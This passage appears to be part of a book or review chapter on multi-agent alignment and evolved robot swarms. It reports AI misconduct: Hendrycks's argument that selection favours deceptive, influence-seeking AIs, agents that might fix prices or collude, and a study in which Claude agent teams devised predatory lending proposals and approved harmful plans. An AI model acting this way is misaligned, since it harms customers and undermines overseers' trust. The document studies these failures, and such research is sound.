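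The size of the damage matters as much as the number of failures. Suppose a society has 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of going wrong in any week, and its defences stop 99% of those that do. On average, one agent goes wrong each week, and one gets past the defences about every two years. The society can survive this if such an agent can wreck only one warehouse, but if it can seize the whole system, the society will last about two years on average.

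Shear also claims that agents inside a shared attractor become more firmly aligned as they get smarter. The claim depends on the agents already being inside, since greater intelligence would help an agent outside the attractor just as much. The same critic argued that nature's reliance on bottom-up alignment doesn't show that top-down design fails, because evolution can't design anything from the top down.

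### When the market does the selecting

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more pessimistic about what selection will favour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection can occur outside biology, in any population that varies, passes on its traits, and copies some variants more than others. AI systems meet these conditions when companies and armies compete, keep building on whichever systems do best, and drop the rest. He expects this to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive when that helps them, and gain influence.

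Suppose half the AI systems in a market spend some of their earnings on protecting people, which brings them no return, and their numbers grow by 5% a month. The other half spend nothing on it and grow by 10%. After 50 months, the systems that protect people make up only about 9% of the total, even if no system ever turns against anyone. A rule that every system must protect people would help, but the systems that met it most cheaply would still grow fastest.

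Hendrycks also argues that the ways evolution produces altruism could work against people. AIs will probably resemble each other more than they resemble us, so selection for helping relatives would favour AIs that help each other.

Hendrycks's conclusion depends on who does the selecting. Muir's hens became gentler because a breeder decided which cages to keep. The same could happen with AI if customers, regulators or developers reliably dropped systems that harmed people. He proposes designing the systems' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is strongest where harm is hard to see or where dropping a harmful system would mean losing to a rival.

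### One cooperative agent among many

Cooperation can also spread by influence, without selection. Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, in *Alignment Propagation* (2026), trained a single language-model agent to cooperate and placed this "seed" among untrained agents. For training, they used a stronger model to generate examples of cooperative play in the Red-Black Game, in which agents discuss their choices and each can gain by letting the others down.

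With one seed, cooperation in new versions of the game rose from 26% to 62%, and with five it reached 96%. The seeds also worked without further training in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. There, 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents.

Some of the rise may come from the seed's own choices, if the count includes them. If one seed in a group of five always cooperated and the other four still cooperated 26% of the time, the group's rate would be (1 + 4 × 0.26) / 5 = 41%. To reach 62%, the other four would have to cooperate about 52% of the time, twice as often as before. Reporting the untrained agents' choices separately would show how much the seed changed them.

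The share of seeds needed depended heavily on how the agents communicated. When every agent heard the whole discussion, 20% was enough, but when agents negotiated in pairs, about half had to be seeds. If half the agents have to be seeds, it might be simpler to train all of them.

The measures cover how agents treat each other. An agreement between two trading agents can be bad for a customer who isn't part of the conversation, and agents that always reach agreement could agree to fix prices. Agents might also pick up bad habits from each other as easily as good ones. A builder could test for this by adding an agent trained to exploit the others and seeing whether the group becomes more exploitative or more cooperative.

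### Playing misaligned agents against each other

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned model from several providers whose interests all differ from hers.

Their central condition is that the user's interests lie within the spread of the providers' interests, or in mathematical terms inside their "convex hull". Write u for the value of an outcome to the user and Uᵢ for its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant k such that, for every action and every state of the world,

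|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ + k − u| ≤ ε

where ε is a small error. No single provider has to be close to the user. It is enough that some weighted mixture of them is.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI models, each made or sponsored by a drug company. Suppose there are two companies, and for a certain type of patient the outcomes have these values:

| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
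|---|---|---|---|
| To the doctor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| To A's maker | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| To B's maker | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Each maker wants to sell its own drug, but the two biases cancel, so the average matches the doctor's values exactly. The doctor tries both models and uses whichever gives her patients better results.

Say the doctor starts with a model that recommends drug A. Drug B's maker then gets only 0.30. If B's maker offers an honest model that recommends no drug, the doctor switches, and B's maker gets 0.55. A's maker would like to win her back for drug A, but she won't return to a model that gives worse results. The competition ends with honest advice, although neither company cares about honesty.

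Now suppose each company also gains 0.30 from any prescription, perhaps because patients who take one drug tend to buy others.

| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the doctor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| To A's maker | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| To B's maker | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Drug B's maker gets 0.60 when the doctor prescribes drug A and only 0.55 when she prescribes nothing. The company no longer has a reason to offer the honest model, so the doctor can end up with drug A. No mixture of the two companies' preferences ranks "no drug" first, because both companies prefer drug A to it. Competition can cancel biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that every provider shares.

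The general guarantee covers any Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own model. If the user picks the single best model after a trial, her result is at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. For example, if the perfectly aligned model would give her 0.80 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.70. The proof generalizes the doctor's case. If the user were doing worse than this, switching to the perfectly aligned model would raise the weighted sum of the providers' values, so at least one provider would gain by offering it. Two further results cover users who consult all the models, but they require stronger assumptions about what users can learn from a conversation.

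The condition might hold by accident if developers all aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models a plain average would then need to work. With 10 possible actions, 10 states of the world, an error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives 415 models, far more than there are leading developers. The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful when developers train on much the same text by similar methods.

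With well-chosen weights, a combination needs fewer models than a plain average does. In one experiment, researchers made 100 variants of a language model by rewording its instructions, and compared their film ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted combination had about 75% less error than the best single variant, while the plain average was worse than that variant. For ethical judgements, where another prompt stood in for the user, the best weighted combination reduced error by about 52%. On opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people better than any one model did.

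The researchers chose the weights using the right answers, so these results show that a good mixture exists but not that competition will find it. They therefore also simulated the competition, with five or six providers and at most nine actions. The user always did at least as well as guaranteed, and often better. In most cases, going from one provider to two brought a significant gain. The 2026 conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the condition is not met.

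Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that providers find an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user judges and uses every model optimally. It also includes only one kind of user. The guarantee doesn't cover providers that collude, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that a provider could make alone. Doctors might notice when two drug companies push different drugs, but they would find it much harder to notice if every model on the market favored prescribing.

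## Moving evolved agents from simulation into the world

The robots that evolved to share food or hide their signals existed only in simulators, where most evolved robots start. Evolution needs many trials, and a real robot can only carry them out in real time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to drive without hitting things. Somebody also has to keep the robot charged, return it to the start before each trial, and repair it after hundreds of bad controllers have driven it into walls.

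In Jakobi's task, scoring a controller took ten 15-second trials, and each of about 1,000 generations required 300 scorings. That adds up to 45 million seconds, or more than 17 months of non-stop driving. A workstation of the time simulated it in about four hours.

But controllers that do well in a simulator often do worse on the real machine. Roboticists call this loss the reality gap.

### Why evolution finds the simulator's mistakes

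Every simulator leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. Evolution tests thousands of controllers and keeps those that score best in simulation, including any that score well only because of an error in the simulator.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) produced such errors on purpose. They measured the random noise in a real robot's sensors and motors, then evolved controllers in simulators with no noise, the measured noise, or twice the measured noise. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated room by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit things on the side its controller couldn't sense.

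Too much noise in the simulation also caused trouble. One robot was supposed to drive towards a lamp. When it faced the lamp squarely, its two light sensors gave readings just too weak to drive it forward, but with the noise doubled in simulation, both readings occasionally jumped high enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

The researchers marked how closely each robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour, out of 10. Each figure averages five evolutionary runs.

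| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| as measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The people who ran the experiment gave these marks subjectively, but the two failures are easy to understand without them. Both are examples of overfitting, in which a system adapts to accidental features of its training conditions and then does badly under other conditions.

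Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose 1,000 controllers would each deliver 50 parcels an hour in a real warehouse, and the simulator's estimate for each is typically off by 5 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best controller will appear to deliver about 66 but will deliver only 50 once installed. With only ten controllers to choose from, the best would appear to deliver about 58. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, but picking the highest of more estimates tends to select a larger error. Real controllers also differ in skill, so a longer search usually finds some true improvement too.

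### Varying the simulator and using the real robot

Jakobi later proposed a way to evolve reliable controllers in crude simulators:

1. List the few features of the world that the task depends on, and model those.
2. Change everything else at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that relies on it will fail some trials.
3. Change the modelled features slightly as well, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

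The changes have to come between trials, because a controller can rely on noise that is present in every trial, as the light-seeking robot did.

He tested this on a robot that drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, didn't contain a junction. When the robot reached the end of one corridor, the simulator moved it into the middle of another. This made the wall behind the robot wrong, so the sensors facing it returned high values in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, and controllers had to learn to ignore those sensors. The simulator also varied the corridor widths from 13 to 23 cm.

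Jakobi put one evolved controller on a real robot and ran 60 trials in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was outside the range of widths the controller had evolved in.

The method depends on the builder knowing what the task requires. That is fairly easy for one robot in a corridor, but much harder for twenty robots that get in each other's way. Too much variation can also prevent any good controller from evolving.

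A builder can instead bring the real robot into the search. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier project by Stefano Nolfi and others in which controllers transferred badly until evolution continued for a few generations on the real robot. Sylvain Koos and colleagues developed a method that occasionally tests controllers on the robot and models where simulation and reality differ. The search then avoids controllers whose real performance the simulator probably can't predict.

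Running real-world tests only occasionally saves time. Testing 100 controllers ten times each, at two minutes per test, takes 33 hours per generation, while testing the best five once each takes ten minutes.

### Evolved networks against ready-made parts

The remaining remedy is to give evolution less freedom. Robot swarms provide the cleanest evidence on this because researchers in Brussels have compared free and restricted methods using the same robots, simulator and number of simulated runs.

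EvoStick, the basic evolutionary method, adjusts the 50 numbers of a small neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Vanilla, the alternative, can only combine twelve hand-made modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or approaching neighbours, and six are conditions for switching behaviour, such as the floor turning black. For example, a robot might approach its neighbours until the floor turns black, then stop until it turns grey. A computer chooses the modules, connects them and sets their parameters, with at most four behaviours in a controller.

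In *AutoMoDe*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) compared Vanilla with EvoStick on gathering and foraging, and Vanilla did better on both. To check whether Vanilla's search algorithm was responsible, they used it to train neural networks. These never did better than EvoStick's networks, so Vanilla's advantage probably came from its modules.

Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) then added human designers in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*. Five doctoral students each invented a task without knowing which methods would be tested. In every task, 20 small robots had two minutes in an arena of about five square metres. Each method had ten runs per task on the real robots.

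| Task | How EvoStick's networks did on the real robots |
|---|---|
| gather in a shelter open on one side | significantly worse than Vanilla |
| form a connected network over the largest possible area | among the best two of four methods |
| spread out but avoid black patches | about level with the other methods |
| cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | worst, with four of ten runs failing completely |
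| gather on a black patch near a light | significantly worse than Vanilla |

For each task, one student wrote a controller freely and another could only combine Vanilla's modules. Both had four hours and could test only in the simulator. Across the five tasks, the students restricted to modules did best on the real robots, although the students had expected the restriction to hold them back. Vanilla came second, and EvoStick and the students who programmed freely did significantly worse than either.

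The researchers then gave Vanilla a better search algorithm and called the result Chocolate. In a second round of robot trials, Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the students who used modules.

Only one student worked on each task under each condition, so individual skill may have affected the results. Programmers also normally test their work on a real robot and fix what goes wrong. The experiment shows that free programming suffers when people can't do that, but not that ready-made modules are always better.

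### When better algorithms stop mattering

EvoStick is a simple method, so a more advanced one might have transferred better. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks, including EvoStick and versions of three well-known advanced algorithms. They compared these methods with Chocolate and with robots that wandered at random. Again 20 robots performed five missions, this time lasting two or three minutes.

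Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using 200,000 simulated runs for each controller. Even at two minutes a run, the same runs on real robots would take more than nine months per controller.

In simulation, all nine methods always scored significantly better than random wandering. Their scores were generally similar to Chocolate's and sometimes higher. On the real robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than random wandering, and the small differences among them disappeared. A builder choosing between Chocolate and an evolved network by their simulated scores could easily have picked the network.

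Random wandering scored about the same in simulation and reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate for controllers that nobody had optimized in it. In the parcel example, this is like picking a single controller without looking at its simulated score. Simulated and real scores diverged only when a search had many chances to find the simulator's errors.

One likely error in the simulation concerned friction. Simulated robots slid past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Real robots also differ slightly from one another. The researchers' laboratory, IRIDIA, gives the example of robots that have to travel between two areas. In simulation, evolution might find a circular path that touches both, but in the experiments some real robots traced squashed, irregular circles.

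Chocolate's robots faced the same friction, but their modules gave them fewer ways to depend on it. In the parcel example, if restricting the controllers reduced the typical error from 5 to 1, the best of 1,000 would appear to deliver 53 parcels instead of 66, which is closer to what it would really deliver. This may also explain why a better search algorithm helped with modules but not with neural networks, since searching harder is useful only if the simulated score predicts the real one well.

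All the methods used noise and random starting positions, so these standard precautions were not enough. Jakobi's recipe also calls for varying things like friction between trials, but the study doesn't show whether that would have prevented the neural networks from failing.

An easier check is to test the finished controllers in a second, different simulator. In a doctoral thesis, Ligot calls this second simulator a "pseudo-reality" and finds that testing in it predicts real performance more accurately than current practice does. Suppose controller P scores 90 in the original simulator but 50 in the second, which has stickier walls, while controller Q scores 82 and 78. Q is probably the safer choice, even if neither simulator matches the real world exactly.

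Restriction has drawbacks too. Hasselmann points out in another thesis that modular methods need experts to write the modules, which is work that evolution was supposed to save. A swarm also can't do anything that its modules don't allow. Nor do modules guarantee a good transfer. In the network-forming task, Vanilla lost a lot of performance, while EvoStick was among the best.

### What newer swarm studies add

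All these comparisons come from one laboratory and one type of robot, with missions of three minutes at most. They don't show what happens to larger machines, or over a working day as batteries run down and wheels wear.

Evolved or trained controllers have also transferred from simulation to other real swarms. Christensen (2016), in *Unleashing the potential of evolutionary swarm robotics*, reports that controllers evolved in simulation worked outside the laboratory on a swarm of robots that move on the surface of water.

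In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations and ran them on three real robots. These networks were larger than EvoStick's, yet people watching the robots could recognize the behaviour for all five missions tested. One controller meant to spread the robots out gathered them instead, but it had done much the same in simulation.

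The largest losses came from a safety program on the real robots that stopped them before a collision and turned them on the spot. The simulator had no such program, so the robots had learned to bump into each other while gathering or driving at full speed. In a mission that required a steady slow speed, the safety program happened to improve the score.

This weakens any general claim that neural networks can't transfer. But three robots have fewer chances to collide than twenty, and Hasselmann and colleagues found that crowding widened the gap between simulation and reality. Training a network to imitate a demonstration may also make it less likely to exploit the simulator than training it for the highest possible score.

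Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulate Less, Expect More* that builders don't always need to close the gap between simulation and reality. Even when the gap is very large, they use very simple simulators to choose what to try on real swarms to get a wanted behaviour, and take their evidence from the real robots.

Many new studies still stop at simulation. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) compares two search algorithms for robots that explore buildings using a single camera. It tests them only in a physics simulator, where swarms trained with one algorithm visited 36% more regions than swarms trained with the other. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) also tests its robots only in simulation. The 36% lead might well survive on real robots, but this kind of difference between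 algorithms disappeared in the Brussels experiments.

### The gap for language-model agents

Language-model agents can adapt as closely as robots do to the conditions they evolve in. Builders usually evolve them on a benchmark or in a sandbox, a closed copy of the systems they will work on. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap for robots into four kinds that need different remedies, and each probably has a counterpart for language-model agents.

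| Gap | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | the simulator has the wrong friction | a live service times out, but its copy never does |
| Observation | a depth sensor fails on shiny surfaces | real requests leave out details that test questions include |
| Distribution | training didn't cover some objects | users ask for kinds of work the benchmark lacks |
| Objective | a simulated part counts as fitted but would fall out | code passes the tests but the project's owners reject it |

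Errors also build up when an agent acts repeatedly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. If its per-step rate falls to 95% in live use, it completes the task only about 36% of the time. These figures assume errors are independent, but in practice an early mistake can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

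The Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent lost about a third of its gain when tested on the full Polyglot benchmark instead of the Polyglot tasks used in the search.

The evolved agents transferred well between benchmarks in only one direction, from SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, to Polyglot. Perhaps skills learned from varied, realistic work carry over to narrower exercises better than the reverse. This explanation is tentative because the comparison used only one evolved agent from each benchmark.

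Malenfant's rewritten prompts lost much more because they relied on an accidental pattern in the training cases, just as the circling robot relied on perfect ninety-degree turns. Malenfant's remedy also resembles Jakobi's, because varying the hidden danger made that pattern useless.

These losses all come from moving agents between tests, and live use could add others. To measure them, a builder needs a reference agent that selection has not adapted to the sandbox, much like the randomly wandering robots. The original agent can serve. Suppose the builder evolves two others from it and gives all three similar live work:

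| Agent | Success in the sandbox | Success in live use |
|---|---|---|
| original | 40% | 36% |
| evolved, free to rewrite all its code | 70% | 42% |
| evolved, can only combine tested tools | 60% | 54% |

The original agent's score falls by 4 points, which suggests that live work is slightly harder than the sandbox. The freely evolved agent's score falls by 28, so most of its apparent improvement did not carry over to live work. The restricted agent looked worse than the freely evolved one before release but performs better in use.

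The result could also be the opposite, because restricting an agent's code doesn't restrict a language model as tightly as twelve modules restrict a small robot. A robot with no module for pushing parcels has no routine for doing so, but a language-model agent limited to a search tool and an email tool can still write almost anything in an email. Limiting the agent's actions too, for example to choosing among approved replies, would be a closer equivalent, but it would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

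Live trials can do damage. An agent that learned to issue refunds freely in a sandbox could spend real money within minutes. To avoid this, the builder can have the new agent propose actions while a person or the old agent does the work. Comparing the two catches a bad first step, but is less informative about later steps because the customer is responding to the person or the old agent, not the new one.

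## Testing a system whose behaviour nobody specified

Comparing agents in a sandbox and in live use shows how they handled the situations that came up. Before releasing a robot swarm among the public, a builder also needs reason to expect it to cope with new ones. Nobody specified how an evolved swarm should behave, so the builder has to state requirements for the result, such as "no robot blocks a fire exit", and check whether the swarm meets them. Unlike a test, which covers only the runs somebody tried, a proof would cover every possible run.

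### The limits of proof

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (Edmonds and Bryson, 2004) uses this result to show that no general method can check whether software meets its specification.

No checker can tell, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. If all possible programs and inputs are numbered, the first ten of each make 100 combinations. Each combination either stops or doesn't, so one table of 100 yes-or-no entries describes them all correctly. A specification can require exactly that table. With a universal checker, we could find the table by checking all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities and keeping the one that passes. The same procedure would work for any number of programs and inputs, so it would determine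 whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible. A similar argument rules out a general method for turning specifications into programs.

The difficulty arises even with very simple agents. Edmonds and Bryson describe agents that hold tokens. At each time step, every agent gains a token, gives some away, and picks which of its fixed plans to follow next based on whether a particular agent has run out. With enough agents and no limit on the tokens, such a collection can compute anything a computer can, so no general method can predict what an arbitrary collection will compute. Edmonds and Bryson go too far when they extend this to any property of these collections. They rely on Rice's theorem, which applies to what a program computes and not to how it is written, so it doesn't prevent anyone from counting the agents or reading their plans.

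These results rule out a method that works for every program, but a builder needs to check only one program and can choose a design that is easy to check, such as a sorting network. Suppose 20 identical robots each have six states, such as exploring or waiting. Together they have 6²⁰ combinations of states, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, far too many to list. But if it doesn't matter which robot is in which state, the builder needs to know only how many robots are in each, which leaves 53,130 combinations. A computer can go through all of these and calculate, for example, the probability that more than two robots will ever be waiting at once. This is called probabilistic model checking, and *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) cites earlier studies that applied it to swarms.

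Counting robots by state simplifies the model but leaves out where they are, and two robots waiting in a doorway matter more than two waiting in a corner. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the real swarm only as far as the model matches it.

A builder can also split the proof of a system's behaviour into proofs about its parts. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. For instance, a contract might state that a robot's brakes will stop it within half a metre if the floor is dry and the load is under 2 kg. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes layers of such contracts, with probabilities attached, for language-model agents. It argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways these agents might fail, so testing alone can't give the assurance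 that safety-critical work requires. But somebody still has to observe the floor to find out how often it is dry.

### Experiment in place of proof

Edmonds and Bryson conclude that engineers should treat a system's intended behaviour as a hypothesis and try to refute it. They suggest that anyone who publishes code for reuse should include testable hypotheses with it, and record each test's range of conditions, number of runs and statistical significance.

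For the corridor robots, one entry might read, "With 5 to 20 robots in corridors 1.5 to 3 metres wide, fewer than 1% of one-hour runs end in a jam." Somebody who wants to use 40 robots can see that the record doesn't cover that many, run the tests and add the results. Confidence in the code grows as repeated tests fail to refute the recorded claims, just as it does with a scientific theory.

Other researchers had advised using no more than ten agents and limiting how much they communicate, so that such systems stay analysable. Edmonds and Bryson object that these limits exclude the messy environments where people most need the systems. Fromm, who also relies on repeated simulation, replies that experiments need a formal statement of what the whole system should do, because that statement narrows the search.

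Fromm also suggests what to predict. Forecasters can describe tomorrow's weather and the general character of next winter, but not the weather on a particular day three months away. Similarly, a builder may be able to predict what kinds of events a swarm will produce without knowing when or where they will happen. A hypothesis about how often jams last more than 100 seconds is therefore more promising than one about where robot 7 will be at noon.

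### What 300 clean runs show

If a swarm jams in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no jams in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A builder who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n runs without a jam give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. Showing that jams happen in fewer than one run in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a jam, which is 125 days of non-stop testing if each run lasts an hour. A single jam in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

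The runs have to be independent. Suppose the builder runs the swarm 100 times in each of three warehouses, and whether it jams depends entirely on the layout. The 300 runs then test only three layouts. If the swarm jams in none of them, the builder can conclude, at the same level of confidence, only that it would jam in no more than 63% of all layouts.

The limit also applies only to the agents and conditions in the test. If the builder lets the swarm evolve for another generation, the test runs must start again from zero. A version chosen for its clean record also needs a fresh set of runs, because that record may be luck. Among 100 versions that each jam in 1% of runs, about five will get through 300 runs without a jam.

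### Reliable parts and unreliable swarms

Testing agents one at a time takes less work than testing them together, but the results don't carry over directly to the whole system. If each of 100 agents has a 0.99 probability of being sound, and their faults are independent, the probability that all are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Copies of the same program probably share their faults. In the extreme case, all 100 agents are sound with probability 0.99 and all are faulty with probability 0.01. The average number of faulty agents is still one, but they all fail together. Edmonds and Bryson make the related point that backups need to be different from each other as well as numerous.

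One faulty agent may not matter if the others can do without it. If faults are independent, a job that needs any 90 of the 100 agents will almost always succeed. People usually expect large swarms to be reliable for this reason, but *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) shows how this reasoning can fail.

The study used ten small robots that travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. No robot can tell which direction the beacon is in. Each senses only whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot blocks it. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference makes the group drift towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots.

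If failed robots simply dropped out, the group of ten could lose five and carry on. Suppose each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. The chance that at least five still work is then over 0.99 after 100 minutes and about 0.29 after eight hours. Extra robots would raise both figures.

A robot whose motors fail while its signals keep working does more harm than one that fails completely. The other robots steer around a completely failed robot, but one that still signals keeps attracting its neighbours and so holds the group in place.

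| Failed robots | Average time to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| one, if it didn't slow the group at all | 328 seconds |
| one, completely dead | 387 seconds |
| two, completely dead | 453 seconds |
| one, motors only | 879 seconds |
| two, motors only | 1,279 seconds, and the group reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

Larger groups are wider and move more slowly, so Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that the time to escape grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. More robots also means more failures per minute. The expected number of failures during one escape therefore grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The number of failures the group can survive, which they put at 10% of its members, grows only in proportion to its size. Working their model through gives these figures:

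| Robots | Time to escape | Expected failures in that time | Failures it can survive | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures, a group of 70 would be about as reliable as the group of 20 is here. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the eight-hour figure comes from other kinds of robots and the 10% figure from trials with only ten robots. The model also covers only one way of moving as a group, and wouldn't apply to robots that can each do the job alone. Still, this one counterexample shows that builders can't assume a large swarm will be reliable.

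Switching robots off to imitate failures would have missed the worst problem, so tests should include robots that only partly work. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also suggests acting early. Dealing with potential faults before they hindered a swarm worked at least as well as reacting to them in almost every case tested.

### Aligned models in a less aligned team

A group can also go wrong even when none of its members is faulty. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that language models that are each perfectly aligned can still fail as a system because of how they are connected and what the group rewards.

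Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model, across 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicts with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the main experiments.

Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects based on cases brought by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that poorer and minority customers bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent. The team's agents, acting as managers, specialists and interns, emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the agent working alone the same list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion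 among them.

The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories attracted more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

A language model scored the consultancy proposals. Their ethics score measures how closely they follow principles adapted from Claude's published constitution, not whether they are ethical in any wider sense. For the software, the ethics score came from the share of false stories it recommended or sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

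| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Refusals explain part of the ethics gap in the consultancy setting, because a single agent that declined the job got a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. The remaining gap is 1.59 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), which is a very large effect.

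People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the single agent's ethics higher, at an average of 0.72 against 0.38. The language model's average ratings for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42. Measured in standard deviations, the difference was smaller for people (0.87) than for the model (1.74), mainly because people's ratings varied more.

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, splitting the task narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns about the consultancy projects, but agents asked only for financial projections or a web search did not. A single agent always saw the whole problem. Second, on the news task, single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as filtering out sensational headlines, while the teams almost never did.

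The agents also failed to correct each other. Some consultants who objected got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized false stories, and a second agent approved it despite having already written a more balanced one. Other agents added caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. One team's proposal for the bank targeted postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and included a plan for documenting the bank's defence against regulators.

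These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts, not from experiments that changed one thing at a time. A builder could test the first by giving every agent the full brief while still dividing up the work. If the gap then closed, narrow views were probably the cause. Team structure seems to matter less, since the gap depended only weakly on it across 90 differently organized consultancies with 3 to 16 agents. Adding review alone didn't close the gap.

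The results for Opus 4.5 show how hard it is to predict a team's behaviour from its members'. The newer model nearly eliminated the gap between the single agent and the team in consultancy and sepsis treatment. On the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. Averages can also hide rare failures. On two consultancy projects, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores. Even if all 15 runs of a project had produced no bad proposals, the true rate of bad proposals could still have been as high as 18%.

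The gap did not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar one, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't format its emails correctly. All five models date from 2025, and the researchers chose tasks that would bring out a conflict, so the study shows that the gap can occur but not how common it is in ordinary work or in current models. A builder can check a particular team for the gap by giving the same tests to one agent and to the whole group. *MAEBE* (2025) provides a framework for this comparison.

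### Measuring whether agents act as a whole

You can't tell from a difference in scores whether the agents worked together or independently. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) tries to measure this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses or how many players there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, the total is 50 when everyone guesses 5 and 60 when everyone guesses 6, so the group will swing back and forth until some agents guess higher than others.

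The measure relies on mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin to choose 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if their choices differ. Knowing one agent's choice tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells you whether it is lit, which is 1 bit of information. Information that only the combination provides is called synergy. If the agents instead always made the same choice, and the lamp lit when they chose 1, either choice alone would provide the full bit, so the information would be redundant.

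For the guessing game, Riedl calculates

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

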